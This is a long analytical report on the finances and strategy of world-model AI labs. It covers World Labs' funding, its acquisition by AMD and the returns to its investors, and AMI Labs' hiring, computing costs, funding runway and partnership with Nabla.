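Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, founded World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner. She had earlier created ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition possible. World Labs' models, unlike AMI's, generate three-dimensional scenes that people can look at and move through.

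World Labs had raised about $230 million before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). It probably raised this in more than one round, because AMD's *Investing in World Labs* dates the chip maker's first investment to the Series B, which normally follows one or two smaller rounds.

World Labs' first product, Marble, builds a persistent 3D world from text, pictures or video. It went on general sale in November 2025, a little over a year after the company announced itself publicly. On 18 February 2026, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors including AMD, Nvidia, Fidelity and Sea. The software maker Autodesk supplied $200 million of it and became an adviser, as Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) reported. Nvidia and Sea were also named among AMI's backers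 20 days later.

World Labs was about two years old and had a product on sale when it got its first billion dollars. AMI got the same amount after 85 days, with no product. Their valuations were still similar. World Labs didn't publish its valuation, but SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026) puts it at $5 billion, compared with $4.53 billion for AMI after the investment.

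In July, World Labs bought SceniX, a start-up that trains robots in virtual worlds. Its newest model, Atlas, can turn a few photos of a warehouse into a virtual copy with moving conveyor belts, where a robot's software can practise by trial and error. This use of a world model is more modest than the one LeCun has in mind, since the robot learns inside the simulation and doesn't use it while working, but it is easier to sell now.

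On 28 September AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, entirely in AMD shares. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, calls it the second-largest acquisition in AMD's history. EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* and Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) report the deal's completion, which AMD announced on 16 November.

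### Why would a lab with $1 billion sell itself?

Li told Bloomberg that World Labs needed more computing power because its ambitions had grown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). This explanation is plausible, though founders rarely give unflattering reasons for selling. World Labs (2026) says the deal grew out of a technical partnership that began in 2025, when the two companies worked on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's chips. If World Labs' $1 billion from February did not look like enough by September, AMI's $1.03 billion may not last as long as its size suggests, at least if AMI starts training much larger models.

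AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke about the talent Li had assembled and designing better hardware by understanding the models that run on it. World Labs had about 70 employees, so AMD paid roughly $117 million per employee. Li is now AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Su, and leads the World Labs team with Johnson and Mildenhall. The company's statement on the sale doesn't mention Lassner, so his position is unclear.

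The sale shows that chip makers are now buyers too, which weakens Radical Ventures' warning that such labs have few natural buyers. The Straits Times also reports that Nvidia agreed in 2026 to pay about $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. AMD already held shares in World Labs, as Microsoft had in Inflection before hiring its staff. AMI's shareholders include Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture arm, but none has publicly expressed interest in buying it.

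### What World Labs' investors earned

The return on the February round depends on whether the $5 billion valuation included the new $1 billion, which SiliconANGLE doesn't specify.

| February 2026 round | If $5 billion was post-money | If $5 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Stake bought for $1 billion | 20% | 16.7% |
| Value of that stake at $8.2 billion | $1.64 billion | $1.37 billion |
| Return | 1.64 times | 1.37 times |
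| Value of Autodesk's $200 million | $328 million | $273 million |
| Fall in AMD's share price that would erase the gain | 39% | 27% |

These are upper estimates because World Labs may have issued shares to pay for SceniX or reward staff, and buyers of research teams often set aside part of the price to retain staff. If AMD reserved a tenth of the $8.2 billion for this, the returns would drop to 1.48 and 1.23 times.

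The earlier investors did much better. Press reports in 2024 put World Labs' valuation at a little over $1 billion. An investor who bought at a $1 billion valuation and was diluted in the February round would have received AMD shares worth 6.6 to 6.8 times the original investment. Anyone who invested at a valuation below about $650 million would have made at least ten times their money.

A gain of 37% to 64% within nine months is excellent for almost any other investment, but it is far below the tenfold return that venture funds hope for from their winners. If AMI sold for $8.2 billion without issuing more shares, its investors would get $1.86 billion, or 1.8 times what they put in, which is a rather ordinary result for a venture fund. The other $6.34 billion would go to the people who held AMI's shares before the round, a very large gain for the founders.

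### A high valuation, a payment and a discovery are different things

People often use "success" for all three, but they can differ widely, as the five labs show. The table lists the investors' returns and the form those returns take.

| Funding | Return | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 2022 | about 1.5 times, reported | Cash |
| Inflection, 2023 | about 1.1 times, reported | Cash |
| H Company, 2024 | Unknown | No public price |
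| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | 6 to 6.4 times | Paper, April 2025 |
| World Labs, by September 2024 | up to about 6.8 times at a $1 billion entry price | AMD shares |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | up to 3.3 times | Talks only |
| World Labs, February 2026 | up to 1.4 or 1.6 times | AMD shares |

Safe Superintelligence's return is one of the highest in the table, but it is an estimate based on what later investors paid. The company's first backers could collect it only by selling their shares. Inflection's investors reportedly earned far less, but they received it in cash.

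World Labs comes in between. Its investors exchanged shares that were hard to sell for shares in AMD, which is worth around $1 trillion and trades every day. AMD may have imposed a waiting period, and its share price had almost tripled in 2026, so the final return depends on when each investor sells. Still, AMD shares are much closer to cash than a valuation is. Hornstein's *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits* describes the sale as part of a very good year for investors who got out through acquisitions.

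None of these sums measures the quality of a lab's research. Inflection trained a strong model, but its founders left within two weeks of announcing the model. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose sixfold without a published result. AMD's purchase shows that a chip maker wanted Li's team and thought its models would be useful. It doesn't show that generating 3D scenes is the best route to capable robots, let alone that predicting abstract representations is. Likewise, LeCun could be proved right about world models after AMI has sold itself cheaply, or AMI's shares could rise for years while its research stalls.

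### How much can five labs prove?

Two of the five labs have paid their investors. If these five were a random sample of similar labs, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would be 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The five labs' results don't settle whether AMI had the roughly 30% chance of a tenfold return that its price required, either. None is known to have returned ten times its first large funding as a whole. But if each had a 30% chance of doing so, all five would miss about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168). If the chance were 1%, close to the record in Bison Ventures' data, all five would miss 95% of the time. The results therefore fit the 1% figure better, but they don't rule out 30%.

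It is also very early to judge these labs. Inflection, the oldest, was founded in 2022, and Thinking Machines in February 2025. Venture funds commonly wait about ten years for returns. OpenAI would have looked like a poor investment at the same age.

The five results are also not independent, although the margin of error was calculated as if they were. The same few companies invest in these labs, hire away their founders and sometimes buy them, and those companies have all grown richer in the same boom. AMD paid for World Labs with shares worth nearly three times as much as in January. If chip makers' shares had instead fallen by half, Li might not have received such an offer, and the comparison that looks most encouraging for AMI would look quite different.

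## What has AMI Labs done with the money so far?

By early December 2026, AMI had hired researchers in four cities and published some of their work. It had not announced a product, a large computing contract or another funding round. Most of the $1.03 billion is probably still unspent. Even 50 people costing $500,000 a year each would have used about $19 million in the nine months since the announcement, less than 2% of the round. Spending could be much higher only if AMI has a large computing bill it hasn't disclosed.

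### The plan in March 2026

AMI expected its two main costs to be computing power and staff, and it expected no revenue in the near term. According to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026), it intended to spend its first year mostly on research, publish its findings and release significant parts of its code. It planned to move later into factories, wearable devices and healthcare, where mistakes can have serious consequences and customers might pay more for reliability.

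LeBrun and LeCun have described different points on the way there. The table counts from the announcement on 10 March.

| Milestone | Time given | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| First talks with corporate partners | 6 to 12 months | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| First real-world applications (LeBrun) | at least 12 months | March 2027 at the earliest |
| Broadly usable systems (LeCun) | 3 to 5 years | March 2029 to March 2031 |

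These dates are compatible, because a manufacturer could try out a model of one machine in 2027, years before AMI has a system that works in many industries. LeCun's forecast of three to five years, which would mean a product by 2031, is harder to reconcile with what he said at Brown University. He told the audience there that, at best, researchers would be convinced in five years that they were on a good path.

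### Who has AMI hired?

IO+ reported that AMI planned to grow from about a dozen people to 50 within six months, or by mid-September. An undated staff list from the French Tech Journal has 27 names, up from 16 on an earlier version. *AMI + JEPA* (2026), the Journal's briefing of 12 October, includes two more people, for a total of 29. The Journal relies heavily on public profiles and will have missed some people, so AMI may have come closer to its target than this count suggests.

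Ten of AMI Labs' 27 people work in New York, ten in Paris, four in Singapore and two in Montreal. LeCun divides his time between Paris and New York. The New York office is in SoHo (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

AMI's two largest offices, in New York and Paris, do different work. Leaving out LeCun, New York has nine scientists and engineers. Paris has five, three of them doctoral students, and more of the managers and support staff. A good part of the scientific payroll is therefore American, so the round is not purely money for European research. Paris's share may grow, since TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, lists five openings at AMI that can all be based there, although the page is undated.

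About half of the people on the Journal's list had worked, studied or interned at Meta. The most important recent recruit is probably Mahmoud Assran, who joined the Montreal office as a founding scientist. He was the first author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, which showed robot arms moving cups in unfamiliar rooms and was the best evidence investors had for AMI's approach.

Others came from further afield:

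- Li Jing, head of pretraining, is a physicist who worked at OpenAI.
- Sanghyun Woo was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.
- Bingyi Kang is known for Depth Anything, a series of models that judge distances in ordinary photographs.
- Brian Li worked on world models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and is now in Singapore.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, is less positive about the recruiting. In August it counted only two or three senior hires from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and predicted six or seven by August 2027. It says AMI may struggle to attract such people because LeCun's hostility to LLMs puts off researchers who have built careers on them, a Paris company pays differently from a Californian one, and "garden leave" clauses can keep departing staff from joining a competitor for months. FutureSearch thinks Google DeepMind is the most likely source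 of hires, because it has staff in Paris and London and works on world models itself.

However, the count is a poor measure of what AMI needs. It excludes everyone from Meta, where JEPA was developed, so it leaves out both Assran and LeCun. Attracting so few people from OpenAI would be a worry for a lab that wanted to build a better chatbot, but AMI is trying to build something else.

AMI also gets research from interns, who cost it relatively little. The French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs Builds Its Next Research Bench Through Internships* describes four interns, three of them researchers from New York University (NYU), who work in the teams of LeCun, Xie and Rabbat. Wancong Zhang, first author of the H-JEPA paper on longer plans, is a doctoral student of LeCun's at NYU and became an AMI intern in May.

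### Has AMI bought much computing power?

No compute contract for AMI is public, though other young labs have disclosed such deals. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection, which develops open AI models, agreed in July to spend $1 billion on access to Nvidia's newest chips, its second large purchase in a month. A contract of that size would commit 97% of the money AMI raised.

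AMI may not have needed one yet. It can rent chips by the hour without telling anyone, and small JEPA models are cheap to train. But AMI wouldn't need a head of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, if it meant to stay small. Four of its five vacancies on TrueUp mention the chips used to train AI (GPUs) and software for running them.

FutureSearch also forecasts AMI's computing capacity, with a central estimate of 0.03 gigawatts in 2028 and a one-in-ten chance of 0.01 gigawatts or less. It calls this figure tightly constrained, in keeping with LeCun's doubts about scaling. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the cost depends on how many chips that power can run, but even this much capacity would be expensive for a company with $1.03 billion.

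### How long could the money last?

AMI has published no budget, so what follows is an estimate:

**Years of funding = $1.03 billion ÷ (yearly staff cost + yearly computing cost)**

The price of computing comes from a contract reported by Rallies, an investors' news feed, in which an AI lab leased 504 Nvidia B200 chips for two years at $16.1 million a year. That is about $31,900 per chip per year, or $3.65 an hour. The price might be lower for a larger order or higher at short notice.

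AMI doesn't disclose its pay, so the estimate assumes that each employee costs $500,000 per year, including salary, payroll taxes, office space and travel. A doctoral student in Paris costs much less than that, and a well-known researcher in New York could cost far more.

| | Smaller lab | Larger lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 300 |
| Staff cost per year | $50 million | $150 million |
| Chips rented | 1,000 | 10,000 |
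| Computing cost per year | $32 million | $319 million |
| Total cost per year | $82 million | $469 million |
| Money lasts | 12.6 years | 2.2 years |

In the larger lab, computing takes 68% of the budget, which fits Radical Ventures' observation that it usually takes well over half. In the smaller lab it takes 39%. If each person cost $1 million a year instead, the money would last 7.8 years in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

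Neither lab would start at full size. If AMI spent its first year with 30 people and 504 chips, at a cost of about $31 million, and then immediately became the larger lab, the money would last 3.1 years, until the spring of 2029. That is about the earliest date LeCun has given for broadly usable systems. Companies try to raise money well before they run out, so AMI would probably be looking for investors in 2028, when it would have at best a first application to show them.

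To make the money last the full five years, AMI could spend an average of $206 million a year. That would cover 100 staff and roughly 4,900 rented chips, or 300 staff and about 1,750 chips. Each additional researcher costs as much as renting 16 chips.

If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment (a rough assumption), FutureSearch's central forecast of 0.03 gigawatts would power 15,000 chips. They would cost about $480 million a year at the Rallies price, which AMI could not sustain for long without new money. The low forecast of 0.01 gigawatts would power 5,000 chips at $160 million a year, and the round would cover those chips and 100 staff for almost five years.

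The money could last longer if computing gets cheaper. At half the price, the larger lab could run for 3.3 years instead of 2.2. Unspent cash also earns interest, and at 2%, $1.03 billion would bring in about $21 million a year, enough to cover two-thirds of the cost of the small operation assumed for the first year.

None of this suggests that AMI is short of money, and there is no public report of talks about another round. The French Tech Journal's timeline, updated in mid-October, still lists the March round as the latest funding. Chloe Giraut-Pierron, previously listed as director general, became vice-president of finance in October, and the Journal wonders whether the change points to a new round. This is thin evidence, since a company with a billion dollars and offices in four countries needs someone to run its finances whether or not it is raising more.

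### Nabla, the first partner

AMI's only announced partner is Nabla, the medical software company that LeBrun co-founded and formerly led as chief executive. According to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, Nabla's board supported his move to AMI in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI's world models. LeCun was already an adviser to Nabla.

Smith reported that Nabla would be the first to get the technology and would use it to develop systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, the aim is to simulate the complexity of healthcare operations and reduce the mental load on staff. Neither source gives much detail about what a doctor would see on the screen.

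Nabla gives AMI a route to real users. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported in *La Machine #86* in the summer that Nabla's assistant supports 100,000 clinicians and handles 40 million patient encounters a year. But Nabla is an odd first partner for a company that wants to model the physical world, because its main product turns conversations into written notes, a job that suits LLMs well. A world model that predicted how a patient would respond to treatment would be valuable in a hospital, but it would need very different data from recordings of consultations, and strong evidence of safety.

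LeBrun holds senior positions at both AMI and Nabla. He was at first Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. In the summer of 2026, Nabla appointed Brian Manning, an American health-technology executive, as chief executive, and LeBrun became executive chairman and chief AI officer. He still oversees Nabla's long-term technology and product strategy while running AMI, which hopes to supply Nabla.

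This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves well. Nabla's shareholders gain at the expense of AMI's if AMI undercharges for access to its technology, and they lose if AMI overcharges or a competitor's technology would suit the task better. Cathay Innovation has a stake in both companies, so it has less reason to care how they split the benefits than an investor in AMI alone.

Manning's appointment helps, because someone other than LeBrun can now negotiate for Nabla and has a reason to bargain hard. It should also leave LeBrun more time for AMI. The two companies have not published the price of the access, how long it lasts or whether other healthcare companies can also have it. Until they do, outsiders have reason to treat the partnership as an agreement between old colleagues. A contract with a carmaker or factory owner with no previous tie to the founders would be much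 stronger evidence of demand.

### Open about research, quiet about products

In September 2026, six months after the round, Michael Rabbat declined to describe what AMI was preparing when he appeared at the All In conference. He said the company would talk about it when it was ready to, according to Begeek's *World models* (2026). He added by email that AMI was still researching and building, and was not publicly discussing a product or a timetable.

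That was more guarded than LeBrun had been in March, when he gave a minimum of 12 months. It also came in the month when AMI's first talks with partners were due to begin. The talks may well be under way, since Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet, a chief of staff in Paris, describes her work as building partnerships with "key industrial players", but no potential partners have been publicly named.

Begeek sees the silence as a defence. A world model could guide a car, control a robot or create scenery for a game, and a lab that revealed its chosen market might prompt larger competitors to enter it first. Labs are also under no pressure to choose while money is easy to raise. A simpler explanation is that AMI has no product to describe because it is doing the year of research it promised. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

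Secrecy can cause problems for a developer's suppliers and potential partners even when it makes commercial sense. Alex de Vigan runs Physicl, which supplies data to developers of world models. He told reporters that he didn't know what the developers used the data for and could make better data if they explained. Begeek doesn't say whether AMI is a customer. A manufacturer deciding whether to work with AMI has a similar problem, because it can read the papers but can't find out what AMI intends to sell.

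AMI has kept its promise of open research reasonably well so far. Zhang and his colleagues released the H-JEPA paper and its code on 5 October. AMI is unlikely to abandon openness suddenly because it depends on universities, where doctoral students need to publish and professors such as LeCun and Xie have academic careers to look after. Openness probably also helps it recruit, particularly among people who left Meta to do long-term research.

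However, AMI has given up little by releasing its research so far. H-JEPA has worked best in simulations, and AMI didn't make the larger RoboJEPA models. Deciding whether to release its work will be harder when AMI has a trained model that a manufacturer would pay for, especially if the model was trained on the manufacturer's own data.

The agreement to give Nabla privileged access suggests that AMI will hold something back, since such access is valuable only if others have to wait, pay more or do without. In March, AMI also committed to releasing significant parts of its code. It could keep both promises by giving Nabla a model a few months early and then publishing it, or by releasing its general methods while keeping the medical versions private.
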